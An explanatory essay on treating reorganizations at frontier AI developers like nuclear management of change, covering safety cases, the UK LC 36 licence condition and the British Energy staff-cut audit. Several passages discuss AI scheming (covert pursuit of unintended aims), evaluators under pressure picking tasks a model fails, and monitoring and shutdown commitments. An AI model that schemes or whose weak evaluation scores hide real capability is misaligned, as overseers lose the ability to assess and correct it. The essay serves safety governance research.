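# Treating Organizational Change at AI Developers as a Safety-Relevant Modification

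## Why an organization can be part of a safety argument

Companies in hazardous industries use a procedure called management of change to assess alterations before making them. Many of these alterations are physical, such as a new valve or a different fuel. In the UK's nuclear industry, the procedure also covers changes to the company itself. Under a licence condition called LC 36, a licensee (the company that holds a nuclear site licence and is legally responsible for safety on the site) must assess how a restructuring, a staff cut or a change of leadership would affect safety before going ahead.

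Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, also reorganize, and some of the teams they have closed did safety work. To decide whether they should assess such changes the way the nuclear industry does, we first need to know whether the grounds for calling an AI model safe lie only in the model or also in the people around it. Engineers have a format for writing down these grounds, which makes their dependence on people fairly easy to see.

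### What a safety case contains

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates its formal introduction in the UK nuclear industry to 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the wider practice to accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, after which critics doubted that following design rules made developers examine safety comprehensively. Reviewers presume the system unsafe until the developer's argument persuades them otherwise. Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence that safety cases are effective, though practitioners mostly think well of them.

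The parts of a safety argument have standard names. A claim is a verifiable statement, for instance that a reactor's fuel will hold in its radioactive products during normal running and foreseeable faults. Evidence is the facts offered for the claim, such as calculations, test results and operating records, and the argument explains why those facts support it. An assumption is something the argument relies on without proving. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, write assumptions next to the argument as "side-claims", where readers can see and challenge them. A defeater is a fact that would undermine a claim. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, give the organizational example of a company that runs a successful drill of its emergency protocol but later shows signs that it might not follow the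 protocol in a real emergency.

A safety case describes a particular plant, so changing the plant can make the case wrong. Suppose the operators of a power station want to replace a cooling pump with a different type. Before anyone installs the new pump, engineers find the claims in the safety case that rely on the old one and show on paper that the new one will satisfy them. After installation, they test the pump, correct the safety case, and update the operating rules, maintenance schedule and training to match.

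The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the UK's nuclear safety regulator, tells its inspectors in *Safety cases* that a licensee should have an adequate safety case before a project moves to its next stage. ONR also warns that a safety case can gradually stop matching the real plant because nobody added up the effect of many modifications.

ONR expects a safety case to consider staffing levels, management, training and safety culture as well as equipment. It regards a significant change in who is responsible for the safety case as important to safety in itself, because the owner has to understand the argument and its assumptions and have the technical ability to act on them. At the periodic review, typically every ten years, the licensee should also consider the cumulative effect of changes in structure and resources, including any loss of knowledge or leadership.

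### A claim about an AI model

AI developers usually set out their safety decisions in a frontier safety framework, which is a published set of rules on which model capabilities count as dangerous and what the company will do when a model reaches them. Buhl and colleagues counted 16 companies in 2024 that had promised such a framework and four that had published one. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, later put the number published at more than 11. A framework applies to the whole company, while a safety case concerns one system. A developer can use a safety case to show that a model falls below the thresholds in its framework, but it must also explain why a model below those thresholds is safe enough. Requirements vary between frameworks and keep changing.

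Goemans and colleagues worked out in some detail what is needed to support the claim that a model is below the dangerous cyber threshold. The danger in their example is that the model raises a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. Evaluators test for this indirectly, using capture-the-flag exercises in which the model must use hacking skills to find a string hidden in a target system. They then compare its score with what people at each level can achieve. A low score supports the claim only if the exercises resemble the real task, the threshold score is set correctly, and the evaluators drew out everything the model can do.

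Drawing out a model's full ability, which evaluators call elicitation, takes skill and time. At its most demanding, it means repeated rounds of new prompts, added tools such as a web browser, and extra training on examples, until further effort stops improving the results. A hurried or inexperienced team will stop too early and record a low score that looks just like a weak model's. So the claim needs a competent team that had enough time. The team probably also needs some power. Goemans and colleagues list as a defeater that evaluators under commercial pressure may choose tasks the model does badly on. A team that can delay a release is better placed to resist that pressure than one that has to fit its tests around a launch date.

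Now suppose the company dissolves the team a month after release. The model and its recorded scores stay the same, but anyone who accepted the claim partly because a capable team backed it needs to recheck that assumption.

Barrett and colleagues applied an assurance method called Assurance 2.0 to the same cyber template. In this method, when someone raises an open-ended doubt about a claim and investigation upholds it, the claim becomes "unsupported", which is different from "false". Every claim above it, up to the top-level claim, becomes unsupported too. If investigation can neither uphold nor dismiss the doubt, the claim stays unsupported. On this reading, dissolving the team does not make the model any more dangerous, but the company now has to explain whether the team finished its tests, whether an outsider could rerun them from the records, and who will do the next round.

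The rule is too strict to apply literally to staffing. People leave all the time, and if every departure left the top claim unsupported, no developer could ever rely on a safety case. A workable version needs a way to tell which changes matter.

### Finished evidence and continuing work

How much a reorganization affects a claim depends largely on whether the claim is about something the company has already done or something it has to keep doing. A reorganization leaves evidence from finished work mostly intact. For example, it doesn't change a score from March, and the transcripts remain available to anyone who wants to check that score.

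Even finished evidence goes out of date. In the sample safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketch, the developer allows a margin for one year of expected improvement in prompting and in the software built around the model, plus a limited amount of further training. Somebody must be there to notice when the margin is used up, because the developer then has to prepare a new safety case. Goemans and colleagues similarly suggest that evaluators keep watching public leaderboards, in case outsiders have found better ways of drawing out a model's ability. A reorganization can also cast doubt on old scores, for example if departing staff report that managers cut the tests short.

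Claims about continuing work are much more exposed. Evaluators may have no way to test a model for kinds of attack that nobody has yet imagined, so Goemans and colleagues fill that gap with three commitments: the developer will monitor for new attacks, revise the safety case if it finds any, and take the model offline quickly if it must. All of these concern future conduct, and a reorganization can end them in an afternoon. The written protocols will survive, but a protocol on file is only evidence that somebody once wrote a protocol. For the cyber example the split looks roughly like this:

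| Part of the argument | What it rests on | After the team has gone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low scores on the exercises | Finished tests and their records | Stands, if the records are complete |
| Full ability drawn out | The evaluators' skill and time at that date | Stands for that date, then ages |
| Monitoring for new kinds of attack | Staff at work now | Lapses unless others take it over |
| Revising the safety case | People who understand the argument | Doubtful without a proper handover |
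| Taking the model offline | Staff on call, with authority to act | Needs a fresh drill with the new staff |

The last row was already doubtful because, as Goemans and colleagues note, developers have strong incentives not to shut a model down or withdraw it from the market. Barrett and colleagues estimated a 67% chance that this doubt would hold up, but their expert panel consisted of copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, so the figure deserves little weight.

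Their arithmetic on the same part of the argument is more useful. They break the claim that the company can detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days into seven components, all of which have to hold. If the components are independent, confidence in the whole claim is the product of the confidence in each. An overall confidence of 95% then requires p⁷ = 0.95, or about 99.3% for each component. If six components stay at that level and the seventh falls to 50%, say because nobody is sure who now covers the night shift, overall confidence falls to about 48%. Barrett and colleagues caution against trusting absolute figures of this kind. A reorganization could also easily affect several components at once if the same team staffed them. Still, a claim that requires every commitment to hold leaves very little room for doubt about any of them.

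### Keeping an AI safety case up to date

Writers on AI safety cases broadly agree that developers should maintain a safety case after release. In 2024, Cârlan and colleagues proposed "dynamic safety cases", which developers revise as circumstances change. Buhl and colleagues call the safety case a living document. They want developers to track whether its figures still hold and to identify in advance the conditions that would force an update. Their examples of relevant changes include a new jailbreak (a way of getting round the model's safeguards), further fine-tuning and wider access, all of which concern the model or its use. They mention internal governance structures as one type of evidence a developer might offer, but they do not list the loss of such a structure among the triggers for an update.

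Feakins and colleagues think the problem starts earlier, because the AI literature treats the safety case as something to write at deployment, based on tests in which the model did nothing bad. In aerospace, they argue, a system is safe to deploy because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and testing is only one step. They also object that the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues places evidence directly beneath the claim about new kinds of attack, with no argument in between. This is the claim that depends on monitoring and emergency response, so the missing argument would have to explain why a monitoring plan makes the claim true, including the role of the people who carry out the plan.

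Researchers disagree about how much the organization matters as models improve. Feakins and colleagues read a paper by Hilton and colleagues as implying that arguments from organizational and training culture are relevant only to low-capability systems. They suggest instead that a system needs a safe organization around it more as it becomes more capable and opaque. They offer no data for this, and the other view has some merit, since a good safety culture is weak reassurance about a system that could cause a catastrophe. But developers will probably also need different arguments as capabilities grow. Buhl and colleagues expect that developers will no longer be able to argue that a model can't do something dangerous, and will have to argue instead that safeguards hold or that the model can be trusted. Safeguards need people to run and repair them, which makes Feakins and colleagues' view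 the stronger one, at least for arguments that rely on safeguards.

Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of aims its developer did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports an outside review by six people, who worked on it for about a day a week over three months. The safety case covers internal deployment, but the reviewers could not establish which teams would use the model, for what purposes, or under what oversight. These details matter because part of DeepMind's argument compares the model with human employees under ordinary oversight. The reviewers concluded that DeepMind had offered assurance only about the product, and not the assurance about process and organization that aviation,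 nuclear power and medical devices also require. They were deliberately adversarial and had little contact with DeepMind, and they could not tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on a release or meant it as research.

Their account does not indicate that DeepMind named the staff or safety teams its argument depends on, and the cyber template names none either. Two examples are too few to generalize to every published AI safety case. Anthropic has issued risk reports on its models, which the evaluation organization METR has reviewed, and those reports may be more specific.

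If a developer's safety case does not mention its staff, their departure does not make any statement in it false. Someone therefore has to determine in advance which organizational changes should reopen a safety argument, who decides, and on what evidence.

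## Electricity liberalization and the first international guidance, 1996 to 2004

In the 1990s, governments began opening electricity markets to competition, and nuclear regulators had to work out which organizational changes matter for safety. In a fully competitive market, an operator earns only the market price for its electricity. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International's summary of a report by the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, a station with high costs or frequent stoppages could become unprofitable, and the pressure to keep it running would be greatest when prices were highest.

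Operators responded by merging, cutting staff and giving more work to contractors. The agency did not consider these changes unsafe in themselves, and thought better planning could even improve safety. It worried more about their gradual effects. Contractors might do so much of the work that the operator's own staff could no longer understand it. Workers might conclude that their managers now put money first, and stop reporting problems. Owners and business managers might lose touch with the technical managers who ran the plants, making it less clear who was responsible for safety.

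### British Energy's staff cuts

In 1996 the British government sold its seven advanced gas-cooled reactor stations and Sizewell B, the country's only pressurized water reactor, as a new company called British Energy. Three months after the flotation, the company announced that it would cut 1,460 jobs over three years, reducing its staff by about a quarter, to 4,800. The Independent's *British Energy under fire over 1,400 job cuts* reported that 800 of the jobs would come from operating staff, roughly a fifth of those at each station. The company expected to save £50 million and denied that it was compromising safety standards. It said most of the cuts came from a programme announced in 1994, before the sale. A commentary, The Independent's *British Energy runs flat out to stand still*, described the cuts as modest beside those at National Power, a privatized fossil-fuel generator that had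 shed 70% of its staff, but as about the most British Energy could properly make.

The Nuclear Installations Inspectorate (NII), the forerunner of ONR, inspected British Energy's procedures for managing the staff cuts in 1997 and early 1998 and found them generally acceptable. The company then submitted poor periodic safety reviews, fell behind on modifications it had promised, and gave some weak technical advice. It also asked to combine the technical teams of its two licensees, one English and one Scottish. The inspectorate refused to let it combine the teams that mattered for safety until an audit had established the effects of the staff cuts. The Nuclear Information and Resource Service, an American anti-nuclear group, later filed the audit report with the US regulator to oppose a reactor purchase by British Energy's American joint venture (Nuclear Information and Resource Service, 2000).

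Between March and May 1999, inspectors interviewed more than 250 people at the two licensees and their main contractors. The plan for the cuts had assumed that a private company could do less work with fewer people. The English licensee cut its staff, but most of the work remained. At the Scottish licensee, the planned work did shrink, but far more unplanned work came up than managers had expected. Both relied on contractors to fill the gaps. Some of the English licensee's contractors were former employees it had just paid to leave, and its remaining staff had to supervise them on top of their own work. Staff at both companies did not record all their overtime, so managers could not tell how much effort the safety work took.

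The English licensee had never worked out the minimum skills it needed to keep, so it was cutting staff without knowing when to stop. It had only one expert left in each of several specialist nuclear fields. The Scottish licensee kept a register of qualified people, but in some technical areas everyone on it was a contractor. This worried the inspectorate because it expected a licensee to be an "intelligent customer", able to specify, supervise, judge and take responsibility for safety work that others do for it. Its simplest test was to ask whether the licensee's staff could do the work themselves if the contractor left, and when they had last done it.

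British Energy had a management-of-change procedure that should have prevented much of this. It required managers to meet preconditions, called enablers, before they released anyone. The inspectorate's audit found that managers had turned some of these into open-ended promises, so that a requirement to provide a trained replacement before someone left became "provide training". Some managers also signed the paperwork after the person had left. Earlier inspections had missed these problems because, unlike the audit, they looked mainly at the procedure rather than its results.

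The inspectors also reported that staff at all levels were committed to safety, that nobody appeared to be suppressing safety concerns, and that managers in some areas had successfully argued for smaller cuts. Some groups thought the cuts had made them more effective. The inspectors judged that the problems were significant over the medium to long term but did not threaten the immediate safety of the stations. They still required both licensees to stop cutting staff until the licensees could show that their workload forecasts were reliable and that their change procedures would protect safety. The report contains 103 recommendations. According to a minister's answer in Hansard (2000), the company had cut just over 1,000 jobs between privatization and January 2000, about two-thirds of the number it had announced.

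### The dispute over Sizewell B

A draft of the audit had leaked in 1999, and the Sunday Times reported that cuts at Sizewell B would leave nobody there qualified to deal with a "severe accident". According to Nuclear Engineering International, British Energy called this "nonsense". A spokesman said the company's licence already required it to keep the resources for an emergency, and that the draft dealt with technical support staff, not staffing at particular stations. Mike Low, managing director of British Energy Generation, said the draft ignored measures already in place and expected the final version to be "far more balanced". The inspectorate stressed that the draft was a working document. It said current stations were operating within acceptable safety cases, but that it had to anticipate declining standards and could not wait until it was too late.

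In its account of the leaked draft, the Nuclear Information and Resource Service reported that British Energy had nobody working on severe accident analysis, had one fire protection specialist for eight sites, and wanted to cut another 300 jobs. The group was campaigning against the company, so its account needs checking against the final report.

The newspaper had probably confused two kinds of work. Severe accident analysts study in advance how a reactor core might melt and what would limit the damage, while station staff respond if it happens. A company can have no analysts and still have a fully staffed control room. British Energy was therefore right to object to the claim about Sizewell B, but its objection did not address the loss of expertise at the centre. The final report, published in January 2000, supports the critics on that point. The inspectorate told the English licensee to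 define the minimum pressurized water reactor expertise it needed and to keep its staff at or above that level. It also told the company to strengthen its severe accident expertise and review its decision to abolish the post of company fire safety officer.

### Canada and the United States

In Canada, Ontario Hydro had kept seven reactors out of service since August 1997 because of a maintenance and repair backlog. Nuclear Engineering International attributed the backlog largely to cost cutting and the resulting loss of experienced staff. The Canadian market was not due to open to competition until January 2000, so the case is better evidence of the effects of cost cutting than of competition.

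In the United States, the main change was consolidation. About 50 companies ran the country's reactors in the 1970s, and the magazine thought as few as a dozen might do so within a few years. British Energy took part through AmerGen, a joint venture with PECO Energy of Philadelphia. AmerGen agreed to buy the Oyster Creek reactor in New Jersey for $10 million. When the Nuclear Information and Resource Service submitted the British audit as evidence against the purchase, lawyers for AmerGen and the seller objected that the audit did not deal with AmerGen or Oyster Creek. The group replied that AmerGen was only two years old and had almost no record, so regulators could judge it only by the records of its two parents.

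### Whether efficient plants are also safe

Many utilities argued that the most profitable plants were also the safest, so competition and safety did not conflict. Shirley Jackson, a former head of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, accepted the link but said a company could be lean provided it got there through a plan that put safety first. Laurence Williams, the UK's chief inspector of nuclear installations, told members of Parliament in 2000 that there was no significant difference between public and private operators. Nuclear Engineering International reported that British Nuclear Fuels, still government-owned, had also been under pressure to cut staff and management layers. Williams thought the general pressure in the industry was economic.

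Others doubted that efficiency and safety would keep improving together. Taniguchi was deputy head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that publishes nuclear safety standards. In *Safety and Deregulation*, his notes for a conference panel, Taniguchi (2002) asked whether the "win–win" could last. He suggested that operators might be using up safety margins to improve performance, and that managing by performance had limits. He raised these as questions for discussion and offered no data.

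The link between profit and safety is weaker evidence than the utilities took it to be. Good managers probably make a plant both safer and more profitable, so profit and safety would be correlated even if cutting staff made plants less safe. The harm may also take years to appear. In 1999, British Energy's stations were operating within acceptable safety cases while the company was losing experts it would need later. A comparison of plant performance that year could easily have missed the loss. Researchers have since tested the effect of deregulation statistically, but in 2000 regulators had little evidence beyond cases like these.

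Staff cuts did not secure British Energy's finances either. Changes to the electricity market reduced its income or raised its costs, and in 2002 it needed a £410 million government-backed rescue, as reported in 4NI's *Government failed to monitor British Energy's problems, say NAO* (2004).

### Three guides to organizational change

The IAEA and the Nuclear Energy Agency did not oppose competition. They focused on how an operator could reorganize safely, and between 2001 and 2004 they published three documents for different readers.

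The IAEA's *Managing change in nuclear utilities* (TECDOC-1226, 2001) is a practical guide for managers, from senior executives to section heads, and for the regulators who assess their changes. It covers takeovers, deregulation and internal reorganizations, but leaves out engineering changes because the industry already had a mature process for them.

The IAEA was mainly concerned that privatization, market pressure and political change were "powerful distractions", especially for executives who had never run a nuclear business. Many utilities had trouble maintaining their safety culture during a transition. Changes imposed from outside, such as mergers, tend to be few but large and are harder on staff, while changes a utility chooses tend to be small and numerous and can interact. The IAEA therefore asked executives how they had assessed the cumulative effect of several changes in one area.

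The guide sets out five steps:

1. Identify the need for change.
2. Evaluate the options.
3. Plan the change.
4. Carry it out.
5. Monitor the results and learn from them.

At the evaluation step, people with nuclear experience should independently review the risks, and the utility should find ways to compensate for any loss of safety. Each change needs a contingency plan and its own performance indicators. Senior managers should oversee every step and afterwards check whether the change achieved its aims. Scrutiny should match the importance of the change. As an example of self-assessment, an annex of more than 20 pages reproduces material from the English licensee that the NII had told to stop cutting staff.

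In 2003, the IAEA's International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group published *Managing Change in the Nuclear Industry* (INSAG-18), a 12-page report for the boards of directors and senior executives who decide on such changes, and for the senior regulators who hold them to their responsibilities. The report explained how and why change can make a high level of safety harder to maintain, and argued that companies should control organizational changes in much the same way as they already controlled engineering changes. It also listed what regulators should review when a licensee proposed an organizational change. Addressing boards directly made sense because a middle manager, even with an excellent change procedure, can do little about a merger that the board has already agreed to.

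The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Managing and Regulating Organisational Change in Nuclear Installations* (2004) is written mainly for regulators. Its key author, Craig Reiersen, worked for the NII, and a C. Reiersen is listed as a member of the British Energy audit team. The paper explains more fully than the IAEA's 2001 guide why the harm is difficult to see. Some effects of a bad reorganization appear early, but others take a long time to appear and become mixed up with the effects of later changes. By then, the company may struggle to recognize the cause or correct it.

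The agency used outsourcing as its worked example. A company that outsources safety work can lose its knowledge of the plant and its ability to judge contractors' work. It can also overload the staff who manage the contracts and lose control of the people doing the work. Before making the change, the company should identify these risks and show how it will counter each one.

The agency recommended that a licensee start from a baseline, a document showing how its current structure and resources deliver safety and where it depends on a single person. Each proposal should state what will change, why, and who is responsible. Staff then categorize it by how much damage it could do if planned or carried out badly, and the category determines how much analysis and peer review it needs. An initial screening lets changes with little or no effect on safety go ahead, provided someone records the reason.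 During the change, managers watch for early signs of trouble, such as longer working hours or more repeated maintenance jobs. If the change fails, they may have to bring back retired staff or restore the old structure. The process ends with a formal review.

Sudden departures and strikes do not fit this sequence, because nobody can assess them beforehand. The agency expected licensees to have separate arrangements for keeping safety work going when they occurred. If a departure then led the licensee to change its structure or staffing requirements, the full procedure would apply.

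### From guidance to requirements

All three documents were advisory. The IAEA accepted alternatives to its five steps if they protected safety adequately, and did not claim that the steps were the best available process. The Nuclear Energy Agency left each regulator to decide how much to examine, how far ahead a licensee should plan its succession, and whether major changes should need the regulator's agreement. It warned regulators not to take over responsibility for the change, and thought examining every proposal would waste their time. It admitted that reliable methods for assessing safety culture were only starting to appear.

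In SSR-2/2, its safety requirements for operating nuclear power plants, the IAEA later required operators to analyse proposed organizational changes in advance if the changes might be important to safety. Its GSR Part 2, on leadership and management for safety, requires a management system that identifies such changes, including the cumulative effect of minor ones, and ensures that they are analysed. The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA) adopted a similar expectation in the reference levels its members use to align their national rules: operators should justify significant organizational changes beforehand, plan them carefully and evaluate them afterwards.

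These requirements do not bind companies directly. *Managing Organizational Change in Nuclear Organizations* (IAEA, 2014), which updates the 2001 guide, explains that the agency's safety standards are binding on its own programmes and that their main users are national authorities. An operator therefore has a legal duty to analyse a reorganization only if its own country imposes one. The UK imposed one through LC 36 in August 1999, before any of the three guides appeared.

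## The UK licence condition on organizational change, from its introduction to 2026

The Nuclear Installations Act 1965 requires the regulator to attach to each site licence the conditions it considers necessary or desirable for safety. In 1999 the regulator was the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which included the NII, and it already had a standard set of 35 conditions. Breaching a condition is an offence, as HSE's *Nuclear Site Licence Conditions* explains. HSE could therefore introduce LC 36 without a new law.

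The existing conditions covered changes to the plant, but ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017) defines a "modification" as an alteration to buildings, plants, operations, processes or safety cases, which leaves out the company's structure and staffing. LC 12 requires that only suitably qualified and experienced people do work that may affect safety. A company could arguably satisfy that condition while cutting so many posts that its remaining experts had no deputies and too little time.

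### The part played by the Dounreay audit

In May 1998 a digger cut a power cable at Dounreay, a nuclear site in the north of Scotland run by the UK Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA). The power failure lasted 16 hours according to the Irish Times' *`Chronic problems' at nuclear plant*, or 12 according to Business Insurance's *Dounreay safety deficient study* (1998), which blamed excavation contractors. The Nuclear Installations Inspectorate (NII) and the Scottish Environment Protection Agency then audited how the UKAEA managed safety there. Their terms of reference, which a minister gave in Hansard (1998), included "the effects of contractorisation".

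The auditors reported in September 1998. According to Nuclear Engineering International, they concluded that organizational changes had weakened the site by bringing in more contract staff, reducing the number of experienced workers and blurring responsibility for health and safety. Business Insurance quoted their finding that the UKAEA could not understand the safety significance of its contractors' work. The UKAEA accepted that it needed a "culture change" but pointed out that the auditors had also found the site "presently safe".

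HSE introduced LC 36 eleven months later. Some of the inspectors who audited British Energy in between had worked on similar audits elsewhere, including at Dounreay, and they found many of the same problems. Dounreay therefore probably influenced the new condition, but the evidence is circumstantial. Nuclear Engineering International reported that Laurence Williams, the chief inspector, presented LC 36 to members of Parliament as a way to control changes across the industry. He also described a third case, British Nuclear Fuels, which had split itself and its Sellafield site into several businesses in the late 1990s. The NII had written to the company with concerns about the reorganization and the staff cuts. HSE was probably responding to all three companies.

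### What the condition requires

ONR's *LC 36*, the current guide for inspectors, dated April 2026, reproduces the condition's six paragraphs. In plainer words:

1. The licensee must provide and maintain enough money and staff to run the site safely.
2. It must make and implement adequate arrangements to control any change to its structure or resources that may affect safety.
3. It must submit any part of those arrangements to ONR for approval if ONR asks.
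4. It must not alter an approved part without ONR's approval.
5. The arrangements must classify changes by their significance for safety, require documents that justify the safety of each change, and provide for sending those documents to ONR where appropriate.
6. If ONR directs the licensee to halt a change, the licensee must stop and must not restart without ONR's consent.

Accounts from 1999 and 2000 mention only the control of change, so HSE or ONR probably added the duty in paragraph 1 later. The condition applies to the whole company, including a headquarters far from the site. ONR reads "safety" in the condition as nuclear safety, though a licensee may use the same procedure for security or environmental matters.

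### From proposal to review

The licence leaves each licensee to design its own procedure. ONR's *Organisational change* (NS-TAST-GD-048, 2024) tells inspectors what an adequate procedure contains. ONR also accepts procedures that follow the industry's own good practice guide.

Staff first screen the proposal by comparing it with the licensee's baseline, which ONR calls the nuclear baseline, and record the result in a register. They should assume that any post or change could affect safety unless someone can demonstrate otherwise, so the procedure also covers departments such as finance, procurement and human resources. A licensee can also use it to assess a long absence or a post that has been vacant for months, even though nobody has proposed a change.

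The licensee screens the change and places it in one of four categories, usually numbered from 1, the most serious, to 4. For Categories 1 to 3, the licensee writes a justification stating the reason for the change, its risks and how managers will carry it out. The risk assessment has to cover the transition as well as the final structure. A new department might work well once everyone has settled in, but an important job might go undone during the move. ONR thinks managers will often need to consult the affected staff about these risks, because many of them know things about their own work that nobody else does.

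For changes in Categories 1 and 2, the assessment must also identify the enablers, or preconditions. A qualified person then confirms that they are complete and authorizes the change.

Someone independent should challenge the category assigned to every change. ONR expects the people who run and check the process to have specific training in it, and warns against treating seniority as proof of competence. For the most significant changes, the licensee should also seek advice from its nuclear safety committee. LC 13 requires this committee to have at least seven members, including at least one who is independent of the licensee's operation. The licensee can reject the committee's advice, but it must then tell ONR and give its reasons.

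The implementation plan should include indicators that give early warning, such as overtime, maintenance backlogs and the amount of training completed. ONR prefers these to accident rates, which usually change too late to help. A large change may also need hold points, where managers check the results before continuing. If failure would have serious consequences, the licensee may need to keep the option of reversing the change for a while. If a long time passes between approval and implementation, someone should check that the original assessment is still valid, since other changes may have happened in the meantime.

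After the change, the licensee reviews whether it did what it planned and achieved what it wanted, then updates the baseline and closes the entry. It also has to review the combined effect of its recent changes from time to time.

### Classification before mitigation

ONR wants licensees to classify a change by the harm it could do if it were badly conceived or badly carried out. At this stage they must ignore any safeguards they plan to add, because the category determines how closely anyone will examine those safeguards. If managers could count safeguards in advance, a dangerous change with an impressive plan would go into a low category, and people outside the department might never check whether the plan would work.

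Suppose a licensee wants to outsource its emergency planning and promises to train the contractor thoroughly. The effect on safety might be small if the training goes well, but the site could be unprepared for an accident if it goes badly. Classifying the change by the worse outcome ensures that someone checks the training plan while there is still time to improve it.

The drawback is that a change gets the same category however carefully it is managed. Good planning should make approval easier, but it does not reduce the scrutiny. In borderline cases, ONR tells licensees to choose the higher category.

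The guide illustrates the four categories with examples, though licensees may draw the lines differently:

| Category | Harm if done badly | Examples | ONR's involvement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Major reduction in nuclear safety standards, with possible effects beyond the site | Sale or merger of the licensee; large-scale outsourcing of a function significant for nuclear safety | Must agree before the change goes ahead |
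| 2 | Significant reduction, possibly affecting a whole site | Significant cut to a team with an environment, health and safety role; new shift patterns | At least 20 working days' written notice |
| 3 | Minor reduction, affecting one plant or department | Small cut to a team; transfer of duties between departments | Can sample the register |
| 4 | Little or no effect | Cut to a team with little or no such role; staff leaving when a project ends | Can sample the register |

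ONR can ask to review a change in any category, and the licensee must then wait for ONR's agreement before making the change. If ONR does not want to review a Category 2 change, it can tell the licensee to go ahead before the 20 days are up. If a licensee plans redundancies that require a statutory consultation with staff, ONR expects to be told before the consultation starts.

ONR's power to agree to a Category 1 change comes from the licensee's own written procedure, not directly from the licence. ONR describes such "derived powers" as administrative arrangements with no formal legal basis. However, paragraph 2 obliges the licensee to implement its arrangements as well as make them, so a licensee that ignored its own procedure would risk breaching its licence. ONR could also use paragraph 6 to stop the change.

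### Boards, parent companies and individual replacements

Management of change extends to the board and the executive team. A new board may know much less about nuclear safety than the old one, even if the organization chart is unchanged. ONR accepts that a change of directors is not necessarily an organizational change, but considers it good practice to assess the risks with the same procedure. It also gives the example of a company that loses independent and authoritative safety advice at the top by removing its head of safety from the board or executive team.

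Parent companies are harder to control because they do not hold the licence. British Energy's two subsidiaries, for example, held the licences for its stations, while the holding company held none. ONR therefore puts the duty on the licensee, which must assess decisions by its parent that could affect safety and show that it can influence them or limit the harm. If the parent controls the budget, ONR may ask to see the agreement between the two companies. The licensee remains responsible for nuclear safety even if its parent caused the problem. This could leave a subsidiary's managers in a weak position, because the parent may still insist on a budget cut after they have documented its risks, and ONR would then have to act against the licensee. A sale or merger of the licensee itself counts as Category 1.

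Replacing a post holder like-for-like does not normally trigger the procedure. The licensee only has to show, under LC 12, that the new person is suitably qualified and experienced. This exemption does not apply when several people change in the same area, or when the replacement alters other people's duties. ONR's 2026 inspection guide puts slightly more emphasis on the wider effects, describing management of change as a complementary check on replacements, intended to pick up risks that an assessment of the individual would miss.

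### Salami slicing

Managers can avoid much of this scrutiny by splitting a large change into small ones, each reviewed less closely than the whole would need to be. The industry calls this salami slicing. It can also happen unintentionally, since a department might lose one post in each of four annual budgets even though nobody planned to cut all four.

The following example uses invented numbers. A site has a radiological protection team of 12 people, who measure radiation levels and check that workers stay within their dose limits. Allowing for leave and training, each can work 30 hours a week. The team's routine work takes 230 hours a week, and a maintenance shutdown adds 60. Managers want to reduce the team to eight.

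| Team size | Hours available per week | Spare hours in a normal week | Spare hours during a shutdown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 360 | 130 | 70 |
| 11 | 330 | 100 | 40 |
| 10 | 300 | 70 | 10 |
| 9 | 270 | 40 | −20 |
| 8 | 240 | 10 | −50 |

If the managers propose the whole cut as a single change, it removes a third of a safety team, a significant reduction that belongs in Category 2. Their plan to hire contractors for shutdowns can't lower the category. ONR receives at least 20 working days' notice, and a detailed risk assessment should show that eight people cannot cover a shutdown alone. The managers could then make hiring and training the contractors an enabler. They could also set a hold point at ten people, the smallest team that can manage a shutdown without help, and monitor overtime and overdue radiation surveys through one shutdown before cutting further.

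Now suppose they propose four changes, six months apart, each removing one person. Each looks like a small cut to a team, which is a Category 3 example, so local managers can endorse it once someone independent has checked the category, and ONR gets no advance notice. A careful assessor might still notice at the third cut that nine people cannot cover a shutdown. But an assessor who asks only whether the team can spare one more person in an ordinary week would find 40 spare hours and approve the cut.

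Keeping the baseline up to date can make the problem worse. If staff change the baseline from 12 to 11 after the first departure, and update it again after each later one, they will compare each proposal only with the current team and never compare eight with 12. ONR therefore expects licensees to consider the cumulative effect of low-category changes on the baseline, and tells inspectors to check the register for similar or linked entries. In this example, they would find four cuts to the same team in under two years.

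Splitting a change can also be sensible, because smaller pieces are easier to manage and have clearer owners. For large and complex changes, ONR recommends an overarching proposal that describes the whole programme and assesses the combined risk. The licensee then makes the changes through smaller proposals, each with its own category. If the licensee gives one of them a lower category than the overall programme, it has to explain why.

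### Evidence from practice

The UK regulator has held up organizational changes. After the British Energy audit, Williams said that the NII would not allow further cuts to safety-related staff until the company had dealt satisfactorily with the findings. Nuclear Engineering International's *The strategy of closure* reported that he thought the company's progress was slower than the NII would have liked but not unreasonable, and that he did not expect it to complete all the recommendations much before the end of 2002. However, the inspectors had done the audit before LC 36 existed, and the NII had already refused to let British Energy combine its technical teams. The case therefore does not show how much LC 36 added to the regulator's power to delay a reorganization.

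Later inspections at Dounreay were more routine. According to ONR's *Dounreay* (2019), an inspection in April 2019 focused on what the licensee had learned from an earlier change. In August 2023, after Dounreay had merged with Magnox Ltd, inspectors examined how it was managing the merger and the changes it expected next. ONR's *Dounreay* (2023) lists the result as Green, meaning satisfactory. By May 2024 the site had started a reorganization called "Fit For the Future", and inspectors returned to check whether it was affecting safety. ONR's *Dounreay* (2024) lists that inspection as unrated.

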